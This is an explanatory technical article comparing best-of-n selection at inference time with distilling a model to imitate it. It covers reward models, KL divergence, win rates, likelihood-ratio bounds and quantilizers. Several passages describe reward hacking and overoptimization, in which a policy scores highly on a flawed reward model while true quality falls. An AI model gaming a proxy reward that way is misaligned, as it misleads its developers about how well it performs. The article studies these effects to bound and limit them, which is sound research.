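# Best-of-n selection at inference time compared with training a model to imitate it

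## The two procedures and the terms used to compare them

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better answers from a language model without changing the model. A system draws n answers to the same prompt, a second model scores them, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. In distillation, developers collect winning answers for many prompts, train the model to produce answers like them, and from then on draw a single answer per prompt. Both procedures are meant to reach the same quality, but they require extra computation at different times. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers for every prompt a user sends, whereas distillation requires a training run beforehand, which changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output.

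Apart from compute, the two procedures may differ in ways that matter for safety: how they behave on unfamiliar prompts, how badly they exploit a flawed scorer, what else the training changes, and what an auditor can check afterwards. Few experiments compare them directly, so much of the evidence comes from theory or from similar training methods.

### Sampling an answer and scoring it

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. It then draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. A setting called temperature controls how varied the draws are. At zero the sampler always takes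 the most probable token, so all n candidates are the same and choosing among them makes no difference. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its Llama 2 chat models, gives 1.2 to 1.3 as the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 candidates from one of them. Even then, candidates with different wording often mean much the same thing, according to the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025).

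A policy is any rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. A model is a policy, and so is a model plus a selection step, because selection changes the answers' probabilities. The reference model is the model that generates the n candidates, before any selection or further training. It has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers.

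The scorer is a reward model. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built theirs from human choices between two summaries of the same Reddit post. They took a model that could already summarize, added an output that produces a single number, and trained it with the loss

−ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r₁ is the score of the summary the person preferred, r₂ is the score of the other one, and σ turns the difference r₁ − r₂ into a probability. If the scores are equal, σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred summary scores 2 higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores 2 lower, the loss rises to 2.13. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over all the human choices. Only differences between scores have meaning. If one summary scores 1 higher than another, the predicted chance that people will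 prefer it is about 73%.

Developers want to raise the gold reward, which is the real quality of the answer. The reward model is only a proxy for it, because the model has limited capacity and its training data cover a narrow range of answers. Stiennon and colleagues found that theirs favoured longer summaries. When people edited summaries to make them both better and shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators chose it 76.4% of the time. They then trained a series of policies under increasing pressure to score well on an early reward model. People liked the summaries better at first and then less, until high scores went with summaries that people disliked. Researchers call it overoptimization when more optimization raises the proxy score but lowers the gold reward. Reward hacking is a broader term for scoring well on a reward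 model or a test without doing what was wanted. Because human judgments are expensive, many experiments use a larger scorer as a stand-in for the gold reward.

### Selection and training, step by step

Best-of-n runs each time a prompt arrives:

1. Draw n independent answers from the reference model.
2. Score each answer with the reward model.
3. Return the answer with the highest score.

Distillation in its simplest form does the same work ahead of time, over a large set of prompts:

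1. Choose the training prompts and a reward model.
2. For each prompt, draw n answers from the reference model, score them and keep the best one.
3. Fine-tune the reference model on the kept pairs of prompt and answer, raising the probability of each token in the kept answer.
4. Put the resulting distilled model into use, with one draw per prompt and no reward model.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that successful versions of the training procedure have used 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, usually sampled at temperatures between 0.7 and 1.0, and that developers have published almost nothing about the fine-tuning settings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives short code for both procedures, with 16 candidates in each. Its training version adds a threshold that excludes prompts whose best answer scores badly, and an option to repeat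 the procedure from the updated model. Both additions are sensible, but with either one, the model is trained to imitate something other than plain best-of-n on the original reference model.

In Lambert's worked example, four answers to one prompt score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. Best-of-4 returns the first and leaves the model unchanged. Given the same prompt again, the system draws four new answers and may return a different one. Distillation adds the 0.7 answer to the training set and discards the other three along with their scores. Fine-tuning then makes the 0.7 answer more probable, and it also shifts answers to other prompts because the same weights produce all of the model's text. Afterwards, a single draw should look more like the 0.7 answer, but it can still be as poor as the 0.2 one. Best-of-4 can also return an answer that poor if all four draws are bad.

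The training set also depends on the rule for keeping answers. Lambert's full table has five prompts with four scored answers each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt gives five training pairs. Keeping the five highest scores in the whole table gives two pairs from the third prompt (0.9 and 0.7) and none from the fifth, whose best answer scored 0.6. Only the per-prompt rule imitates best-of-n. Keeping the highest scores overall favours prompts on which the model already scores well.

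The term "rejection sampling" is ambiguous in this literature. Some authors use it for best-of-n itself, while Lambert and *Foundations of Large Language Models* use it for fine-tuning on the responses that best-of-n selects.

### Three ways to measure the change

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) includes a toy model that is enough to define the usual measures. The model has two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability 1/2. Best-of-4 returns the bad answer only when all four draws are bad, which happens one time in 16.

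KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a new policy q and a reference model p, it is the average of ln(q/p) over answers drawn from q, measured in nats. If the good answer's probability rises from 1/2 to 15/16 and the bad answer's falls from 1/2 to 1/16, the log ratios are 0.63 and −2.08, and weighting them by 15/16 and 1/16 gives 0.46 nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. Beirami and colleagues treat a small value as a sign that the new policy has kept most of the reference model's abilities. The calculation needs only the probabilities of answers, so it applies to best-of-n even though best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights. The divergence is also averaged over a chosen set of prompts, so a small value doesn't guarantee that the policies are similar on other prompts.

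The win rate is the probability that a judge prefers an answer from one policy to an answer from the reference model. In the toy model, the probability is 15/32 that best-of-4 gives the good answer and the reference model gives the bad one, and 1/2 that the two tie. Counting a tie as half a win gives a win rate of 72%. In a model whose answers never tie, it would be 80%, because the reference model's answer would be the best of the five draws only one time in five. Both figures assume that the judge is the scorer used for selection, and they can change considerably with a different judge. When Meta's team compared its chat models with ChatGPT, the Meta models' lead was smaller with GPT-4 as judge than with Meta's own reward model.

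The reward quantile of an answer is the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. The toy model's bad answer has a quantile of 0.5 and its good answer a quantile of 1. Real models have too many possible answers to count exactly, so *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) estimates the quantile from a sample, with 16 draws per prompt in its summarization experiments. If Lambert's four answers are the sample, the one that scored 0.5 has an estimated quantile of 3/4. Replacing the 0.7 with 70 would change neither the estimated quantiles nor the winner, because quantiles and best-of-n both use only the order of the scores.

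### Reinforcement learning as the usual comparison

Among training methods, researchers most often compare best-of-n with KL-penalized reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The algorithm maximizes the score minus β times the log ratio of the answer's probability under the current model to its probability under the reference model. Averaged over the current model's answers, this log ratio is the KL divergence, and β sets how strongly it is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps answers close to those on which the reward model was trained. Meta set β at 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for its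 larger ones. This method changes the weights, as distillation does, but it also uses the answers that scored badly, which simple distillation discards. A result about reinforcement learning therefore does not carry over to distilled models without further argument.

### A short history

In their 2020 work on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-n partly to compare metrics. They picked the summary that a given metric scored highest from larger and larger sets, and asked people to judge when the results stopped improving. ROUGE, an older metric based on word overlap, peaked earlier and at a lower quality than the reward models did.

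*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that browsed the web to answer questions and relied mainly on best-of-n selection to improve its answers. The system generated 4, 16 or 64 answers, and a reward model selected the best, with no extra training. People preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. A version trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model won only 58% of such comparisons. Nakano and colleagues suggest that selection benefited from having more attempts, and that because the web is unpredictable, many attempts reach more pages, which the reward model can then judge with hindsight. However, selection used far more computation, generating 64 answers where the reinforcement learning version generated one, and the comparison included no distilled model.

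Llama 2 brought fine-tuning on selected answers into a major model release in 2023. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the candidates, and the smaller models trained on the selected answers. The broader idea of amplifying a model with extra computation and then distilling the result back into it is older. Stiennon and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Best-of-n is about the simplest way to do the amplification. In 2024, Sessa and colleagues made the target explicit by training a model to match the whole distribution of best-of-n answers.

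### Selected answers in training now

Fine-tuning on selected answers has become a common stage of training, though developers seldom use the plain form described above. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, name Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 among the pipelines that use this kind of selection. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 was fine-tuned on curated reasoning, trained with reinforcement learning, fine-tuned on the best outputs of the resulting model, and then trained with reinforcement learning again. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a vision-language model for physical tasks. Its developers filter the outputs of a model trained by reinforcement learning, use them to train a new model from the pretrained checkpoint, and then run a last round of reinforcement learning.

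For agents, which act over many steps, the selector is often a test or a judge that passes or fails each attempt. *Marathoner* (2026) kept 40,820 attempts by the model Kimi K3 that passed every unit test and trained a much smaller model on them. *MintAct* (2026) trained one specialist per domain by reinforcement learning, used a judge model to select the successful attempts, and merged the specialists into a single model by fine-tuning on those attempts. *RubricHub* (2026) is the closest to best-of-n, since it keeps the highest-scoring of K answers above a threshold, but its candidates come from several models. These variants are only indirect evidence about best-of-n distillation, because a pass-or-fail filter can keep several answers to a prompt or none, and a student trained on another model's answers picks up that model's habits along with the effect of selection.

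Not all fine-tuning selects among attempts. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a phase that used every attempt, right or wrong. How much the fine-tuning stage adds probably depends on the model. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports that skipping it and going straight to training on preference pairs lowered the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 42.8 to 37.1, and that of a model with 27 billion from 79.6 to 78.8.

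Best-of-n is still used at inference time. Lambert notes that related techniques often run in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query. Dai and Du (2026) point out in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* that selection at inference time also lets an operator switch to a new scorer without retraining the generator.

### What could still differ

Even if the distilled model gave every answer to the training prompts exactly the probability that best-of-n gives it, the two procedures would still differ. They might behave differently on unfamiliar prompts, where best-of-n still draws and scores candidates while the distilled model relies only on its weights. Training also changes those weights, which the model uses for every other task. Each use of best-of-n produces n candidates with n scores, which an operator can store and inspect, whereas a single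 draw from the distilled model produces one answer and no score. Real training only approximates an exact match, so some differences between the two may be copying errors.

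## How best-of-n changes the output distribution

For a given prompt, the reference model's probabilities and the reward model's ranking determine exactly how often best-of-n returns each answer. A model distilled from best-of-n shares the properties of this distribution only to the extent that it reproduces the distribution accurately.

### The largest of n random points

All possible answers to a prompt can be arranged on a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing reward. Each answer occupies a segment whose length is its probability under the reference model, and the segment's right end is the answer's reward quantile. Drawing an answer from the reference model is then the same as picking a uniformly random point on the line and returning the answer there. Best-of-n picks n such points and returns the answer at the rightmost one.

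All n points fall to the left of a position t with probability tⁿ. If an answer's segment runs from a to b, best-of-n returns that answer when the furthest point lands between a and b, which happens with probability

bⁿ − aⁿ.

Beirami and colleagues derive the formula this way and give an example with three answers. The reference model's probabilities for them are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, from worst to best. Best-of-4 returns the worst answer with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.008, the middle one with 0.9⁴ − 0.3⁴, or 0.648, and the best one with 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.344. The best answer becomes more than three times as likely, the worst is almost never returned, and the middle one's probability hardly changes.

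Real answers usually run to many tokens, so each one has a tiny probability and a very short segment. For a short segment at quantile Q, bⁿ − aⁿ is close to the segment's length times nQ^(n−1). Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, treat the answers as continuous, which makes the relation exact:

best-of-n density = reference density × nQ^(n−1).

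With n = 4, an answer at the top of the ranking becomes 4 times as likely, a median answer half as likely, and an answer at the 10th percentile 1/250 as likely.

### KL divergence and win rate

The KL divergence is the average, over answers that best-of-n returns, of the logarithm of that factor:

average of ln(nQ^(n−1)) = ln n + (n−1) × (average of ln Q).

For these answers, Q is the largest of n uniform draws, and its logarithm averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore ln n − (n−1)/n.

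An answer with quantile Q beats a fresh answer from the reference model with probability Q, so the win rate of best-of-n is the average quantile of the answers it returns. Integrating Q × nQ^(n−1) from 0 to 1 gives n/(n+1).

The last column of the table gives the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to the same set of answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives the formula.

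| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.47 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 0.78 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 99.6% | 0.97 |

Going from 16 to 256 candidates takes 16 times as much computation and adds 5.5 percentage points to the win rate. The divergence also grows slowly. Reaching 10 nats would take about 60,000 candidates, so the computation needed for sampling limits how far best-of-n can move from the reference model in practice. Training doesn't have this limit, as Lawrence Chan points out in a comment on Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), a forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback. According to Chan, reinforcement learning often finds sentences 30 nats or more from the base model, and best-of-n would need about 10¹³ samples to go that far.

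### When the candidates repeat

For years, researchers including Stiennon and colleagues treated ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound, and that it can be far too high. In their toy model with two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most raise the good answer's probability from 1/2 to 1. The true divergence is

ln 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(x) = −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x),

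and it never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. For n = 256 the standard formula gives 4.55.

The error comes from repeated answers. Once one candidate is the good answer, further copies of it change nothing. Every point in a segment of the line from 0 to 1 stands for the same answer, so it makes no difference to the user which of those points wins. But a point near the right end of a segment is more likely to win than one near the left end, and the formula includes this variation in the divergence.

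Beirami and colleagues also show that the formula's error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability that two independent draws give the same answer. If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ, so the formula is nearly exact when n²δ is far below 1. Long answers usually meet this condition easily. An answer of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.8, has a total probability of about 2 in 10 billion. If no answer is more likely than that, the error at n = 256 is below 0.0001 nats. The formula can be less accurate for short factual answers. When a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model was asked "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already clearly too high at around 20 candidates.

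When the best answer is rare, the true divergence rises in steps as n grows. In another of their examples, the best of five answers has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four are equally likely. The divergence first levels off near 1.4 nats, because best-of-n soon selects the second-best answer almost every time. It starts to climb again as n nears 10,000 and the best answer begins to appear among the candidates, and it eventually approaches 9.2 nats.

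To replace the formula, Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that needs only ε, the reference model's probability of the answer that best-of-n returned:

(1−ε)ⁿ × [ln n + (n−1) ln(1−ε) − (n−1)/n] + [1 − (1−ε)ⁿ] × ln([1 − (1−ε)ⁿ]/ε).

An evaluator computes this for many returned answers and takes the average. In the two-answer model with n = 4, the estimator gives 0.50 nats, while the true value is 0.46 and the standard formula gives 0.64. The estimate never exceeds the standard formula's value. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that on average it never falls below the true value. They have no proof, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests are consistent with the conjecture. The estimate can be noisy when a rare answer appears among the candidates only some of the time.

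Because the formula is an upper bound, earlier studies that plotted reward or win rate against it overstated how far best-of-n had moved from the reference model, so the method's true trade-off was at least as good as they reported. Mroueh later extended the bound to infinite sets of answers and to cases where different answers have equal rewards, and showed that the formula is exact if each answer has its own reward and the rewards have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

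Repeats and ties also affect the win rate. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is at most n/(n+1), and it falls short of that bound by at most (n−1)/2 times the probability that two draws coincide. In the two-answer model, the win rate tends to 75% as n grows, because the reference model also gives the good answer half the time, and the two then tie. If ties count as full wins, the bound no longer holds. In the same model, best-of-4 would then have a win rate of 96.9%, well above the bound of 80%. A reported win rate for short or repetitive answers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted.

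### Close to the best possible trade-off

Gui and colleagues asked which policy has the highest win rate at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Since the win rate is the average quantile Q, this problem is KL-penalized reinforcement learning with Q as the reward.

Problems of this kind have a standard solution called exponential tilting. For a reward r and penalty weight β, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and divides by a constant Z so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the objective for any policy π:

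average reward − β × KL(π from reference) = β ln Z − β × KL(π from tilted policy).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on π, and the second is smallest when π is the tilted policy itself.

With Q as the reward and c = 1/β, the ideal policy multiplies each probability by a factor proportional to e^(cQ). Its win rate is 1/(1−e^(−c)) − 1/c, and its divergence is c times the win rate, minus ln((e^c − 1)/c). At the divergence of best-of-2, 0.19 nats, the ideal policy wins 67.6% of comparisons and best-of-2 wins 66.7%. This gap of 0.9 percentage points is the largest for any n, and it falls to 0.4 points for n = 4 and about 0.01 for n = 16. The two win rates are close because the best-of-n factor nQ^(n−1) equals n × e^((n−1) ln Q), and ln Q is nearly Q − 1 when Q is near 1, as it is for most answers that best-of-n returns.

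The theorem measures unwanted change by KL divergence, but Gui and colleagues themselves doubt that this captures all of it. In their experiments, response length varied widely between trained models, and the estimated divergence did not reflect this. Two policies with nearly the same trade-off between win rate and divergence can also give quite different answers. In their three-answer model, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n and the ideal policy could assign very different probabilities to the answers even though their win rates at equal divergence were almost the same. A distilled model that matches best-of-n on win rate and KL divergence may therefore still have a different distribution.

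### Only the ranking counts

Best-of-n is itself the exact solution of a reinforcement learning problem, one with the logarithm of the quantile as its reward. With reward ln Q and penalty weight β = 1/(n−1), the tilting factor is

e^((n−1) ln Q) = Q^(n−1),

which is the best-of-n factor apart from the constant n. Sessa and colleagues derived this equivalence as the basis for their distillation method. When answers can repeat, the reward needs a small correction, between 0 and (ln n)/(n−1). The number of candidates thus plays the part of the penalty: n = 4 corresponds to a weight of 1/3, and n = 256 to a weight of 1/255.

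Like the quantile, this reward depends only on the order of the scores. The logarithm makes it much more sensitive to bad answers than to good ones, so moving from quantile 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much reward as moving from 0.5 to 1. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that both properties make their reward harder to hack than raw scores.

Chan gives an example of how using raw scores can go wrong. A million ordinary sentences have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence mistakenly gets a reward of 100,000. If a system samples at random from the sentences that score above 99, it returns the adversarial one about once in 10,000 times. Best-of-100 gives the same figure if all the sentences are equally likely. With exponential tilting on the raw scores, β has to be above about 7,200 to return the adversarial sentence less than half the time, and at that setting the best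 ordinary sentence is only 1.4% more likely than the worst. Chan notes that developers can avoid this by clipping extreme scores. Using only the ranking, as best-of-n does, gives no protection when the reward model places many bad answers near the top, so the gold reward can then fall as n grows.

### How much reward selection can add

The ranking fixes the win rate, but the gain in average reward also depends on how widely the scores vary. Mroueh assumes that the reference model's scores have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning roughly that extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any policy with KL divergence D then gains at most

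σ√(2D).

With σ = 1, the bound on the gain is 1.13 for best-of-4, 1.92 for best-of-16 and 3.02 for best-of-256. The bound is fairly tight. If the scores are normally distributed, best-of-4 gains 1.03 and best-of-16 gains 1.77. The same bound applies to trained policies, whatever the algorithm. Heavier tails allow more extreme scores and so raise the bound. For sub-Gamma tails, Mroueh adds a term proportional to D.

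These limits apply to the proxy score. If the reward model's error is at most ε on every answer, the gain in gold reward differs from the gain in proxy score by at most 2ε times the total variation distance. Bounding the error on every answer is a demanding assumption, because a reward model that is accurate on typical answers can still be badly wrong on a few rare ones.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replace the upper bound with an exact value for the exponentially tilted policy. The gain in reward is β times the Jeffreys divergence between the tilted policy and the reference model. KL divergence depends on which policy's answers are averaged over, and the Jeffreys divergence is the sum of the two directions. To prove the result, they start with the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, which is r/β − ln Z. Its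 average under the tilted policy minus its average under the reference model is the Jeffreys divergence, and the subtraction cancels ln Z, leaving the reward gain divided by β. The result needs no assumption about tails. They can also use samples from the reference model alone to estimate the whole curve of best possible reward against divergence before any training.

The study compared three methods with this curve, using a model of 1 billion parameters for summarization and one of 7 billion for safety. Best-of-n stayed on or near the curve as n ranged from 1 to 10,000. PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, were well below it at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. This is strong evidence that best-of-n used divergence more efficiently than reinforcement learning did in these experiments. The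 study did not include a distilled model, so it does not show how much of this advantage remains when a model is trained to imitate the selection.

Best-of-n can fall further short of the best possible average reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three answers whose probabilities are 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.42 nats and an average reward of 0.24, while a tilted policy with the same divergence averages 0.32. Best-of-4 often returns the middle answer, which ranks above three quarters of the reference model's output but has a low reward. The tilted policy gives more weight to the third answer because its reward is much higher. In this example, best-of-n gets close to the optimum only at around 50 candidates.

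The paper's alternative, soft best-of-n, also draws n candidates but then picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(r/λ). When λ is close to 0, it almost always picks the highest-scoring candidate. When λ is very large, it picks each candidate with nearly equal probability, which is close to sampling the reference model once. For a fixed λ, it approaches the tilted policy with β = λ as n grows. Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) give a short proof of this for bounded rewards in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*. How fast it converges depends heavily on λ. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the remaining divergence from the tilted policy is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n, which is 0.09 nats for 16 candidates at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0.1, bringing the bound down to 1 nat takes about 5,500 candidates. Soft best-of-n also depends on the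 size of the scores, so switching to it gives up the protection of using only their ranking.

Whether best-of-n is near-optimal depends on the goal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) compares methods that can only draw samples and score them. Among these, best-of-n is suboptimal for average reward but optimal up to a logarithmic factor for win rate. The paper argues that win rate is often the more natural goal. This is reasonable for reward models trained on pairwise choices, since people who choose between two answers don't say how much better one is.

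*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) bounds how far best-of-n falls short of the ideal policy in terms of coverage, the probability that the reference model gives to good answers. If rewards are bounded and the reward model has no errors, the shortfall vanishes once n is large enough to make up for poor coverage. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) relates best-of-n to ordinary KL-penalized reinforcement learning in the limit of very long answers. It allows each token to depend on earlier ones, as in a real language model, whereas an earlier proof assumed independent tokens.

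### A limit on every answer's probability

The guarantee most relevant to safety has a two-line proof. Let S be any set of answers, and let p be the probability that one answer sampled from the reference model is in S.

1. Best-of-n can return an answer from S only if at least one of the n candidates is in S.
2. The probability of that is 1 − (1−p)ⁿ, which is at most np.

Best-of-n can make any output at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model, a result called the likelihood-ratio bound. If the reference model writes a dangerous answer once in a million draws, best-of-16 returns one at most 16 times in a million, however bad the reward model is. The proof doesn't depend on the scores, so the bound also covers soft best-of-n and any other rule for choosing among n candidates, including one designed to pick the worst. The bound also implies that the expected value of any nonnegative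 function of the output is at most n times its expected value under the reference model.

A limit on KL divergence constrains rare answers much less than the likelihood-ratio bound does. A policy 1.84 nats from the reference model, the same distance as best-of-16, could return an answer about 16% of the time even if the reference model gives it only once in a million samples. KL divergence is an average, so a policy can use nearly all of it on a single rare answer. A distilled model satisfies the likelihood-ratio bound if it copies best-of-n exactly, but an approximate copy with a small average error can still break the bound on rare answers. This is a mathematical result and doesn't show how often trained models break the bound.

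The bound is useful only if the reference model is fairly safe. If the model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, the bound for n = 100 is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The bound also weakens when selection is repeated. An agent that chooses the best of 4 actions at each of 10 steps can make a particular sequence of actions up to 4¹⁰ (about a million) times as likely as it was under the reference model.

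Jessica Taylor studied limits of this kind in her 2015 work on what she called quantilizers. She was concerned about systems that maximize an objective that omits something their operators care about. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and doesn't consider whether it might cause a crash. A q-quantilizer samples at random from the top fraction q of a trusted base distribution instead of searching for the highest-scoring action, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. In his comments, Chan quotes Taylor's optimality theorem, which states that a quantilizer with q = 1/t has the highest expected score of any policy that keeps every possible expected cost to at most t times its base value.

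Chan describes best-of-n as an approximation to a quantilizer. With q = 1/n, neither method makes any answer more than n times as likely as it is under the reference model, but their distributions differ. A quantilizer with q = 1/4 treats all answers in the top quarter alike and never returns any others. Best-of-4 favours higher answers gradually, and it returns one from the bottom half 1 time in 16. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that amounts to a quantilizer, which draws answers until one's score reaches a threshold. This procedure has a higher win rate than best-of-n for the same average number of draws. If a quarter of the reference model's answers pass, it needs 4 draws on average and wins 87.5% of the time, compared with 80% for best-of-4. But its win rate is lower than that of best-of-n for the same divergence from the reference model. In this example it moves 1.39 nats,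 and at about that distance best-of-10 wins 90.9% of the time.

Taylor's theorem shows that a quantilizer is the best choice when nothing is known about the hidden cost. Chan adds that KL-penalized reinforcement learning is optimal for a different worst case, in which the true reward could be any function close enough to the proxy. The choice between them depends on which kind of error is more likely. The quantilizer, which bounds the likelihood ratio, is safer if the reward model might be completely wrong about some rare answers.

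### Divergence from prompt to prompt

In the continuous case, divergence and win rate depend only on n, so both are the same for every prompt, as Gui and colleagues point out. Best-of-16 diverges from the reference model by 1.84 nats whether the prompt requests a poem or medical advice, even if the candidates' scores are nearly equal for one and far apart for the other. The exceptions are prompts with only a few likely answers, where repeated candidates make the divergence smaller.

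Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning on raw scores changes the output distribution more on prompts where the scores vary more. If the scores on a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the ideal policy's divergence is s²/(2β²). With β = 1, the divergence is 0.125 nats when s = 0.5 and 2 nats when s = 2. The average divergence over all prompts can therefore be modest even when the divergence on some of them is very large.

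Uneven divergence helps if the differences in spread are real, because the policy then changes most where better answers are available. If the spread comes from the reward model's errors, the policy changes most where the scores are least reliable. In the same comment thread, Buck Shlegeris accepts that reinforcement learning and best-of-n differ in this way but sees no reason to expect either to predictably exploit a flawed reward model more than the other.

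A distilled model is trained to imitate best-of-n, whose divergence is even across prompts, but fine-tuning minimizes the average error over the training prompts. The model can copy best-of-n closely on common kinds of prompt and poorly on rare ones, so its own divergence may be uneven.

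## Methods for training a model to imitate best-of-n

Every method for distilling best-of-n trains the model toward roughly the same distribution, but no trained model reproduces it exactly. The training loss strongly affects which errors remain. With some losses, the model still gives bad answers that selection would have removed, while with others it loses good answers that selection would have kept.

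### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest training data are pairs of a prompt and its winning answer. The loss is the average of −ln π(y), where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to the winning answer y. As Sessa and colleagues point out, minimizing this loss minimizes a KL divergence. If B is the best-of-n distribution and both averages run over answers from B, then

KL(B from π) = average of ln B(y) − average of ln π(y).

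The first average doesn't depend on the model, and the rest is the training loss. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, training would therefore end at π = B.

Researchers call this direction forward KL because it averages over the target's answers. Backward KL averages over the model's own answers. Both are zero for a perfect copy, but they penalize different mistakes. In the three-answer example from Beirami and colleagues, best-of-4 almost never returns the worst answer. The table compares best-of-4 with two imperfect copies.

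| | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Forward KL | Backward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.008 | 0.648 | 0.344 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad copy | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Narrow copy | 0.002 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The broad copy is much closer to the target in forward KL, even though it gives the worst answer one time in five. The narrow copy is closer in backward KL, even though it almost never gives the best answer. Forward KL is large when the model rarely gives an answer that the target gives often. A model trained to minimize forward KL that can't match the target exactly will therefore spread its probability over all the target's answers, and will also give some probability to answers that selection would have rejected.

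According to Sessa and colleagues, this class of methods includes Llama 2's use of selected answers and RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning), which Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Aletheia* (2026), a study of how to train models that check code, describes the original RAFT as a loop. Each round samples from the current model N answers to every prompt in a batch, scores them with a reward model, and fine-tunes on the K highest-scoring prompt-answer pairs.

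The method's main weakness is that it learns slowly. Gui and colleagues saw only a marginal improvement over the reference model, and Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, could not get high reward and low divergence together this way. The gradient suggests one reason. At the start of training the model is the reference model, and fine-tuning a model on a fair sample of its own answers changes nothing on average. The average update from winners is therefore the average, over all the reference model's answers, of

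(nQ^(n−1) − 1) × ∇ ln π(y),

where Q is the reward quantile and ∇ ln π(y) is the change in the weights that makes y more probable. With n = 4, the weight is 3 for an answer at the top of the ranking, −0.5 for a median answer and −1 for one at the bottom. Training does lower the probability of bad answers on average, but it never sees most of them. The downward push comes only from their absence among the winners, so it takes many examples to separate the effect of selection from accidents of wording.

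Selection rules other than best-of-n can also supply the training data. If a developer accepts each answer with probability e^((r − r_max)/β), where r is the answer's reward and r_max is the highest possible reward, the accepted answers are exact samples from the exponentially tilted policy. But with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, an answer that scores 0.5 is accepted only 0.7% of the time. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) shows that rules that take less compute, which always keep a fixed fraction of the samples, still solve a KL-penalized problem with a reshaped reward. For best-of-n, the reshaped reward is the log quantile.

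### When the scorer only passes or fails

In mathematics and programming, the scorer is often a checker that accepts or rejects an answer. The accepted answers are then exact samples from the reference model conditioned on passing. Dai and Du note that fine-tuning on them minimizes forward KL to this conditional distribution, while KL-penalized reinforcement learning with a vanishing penalty minimizes backward KL to the same distribution.

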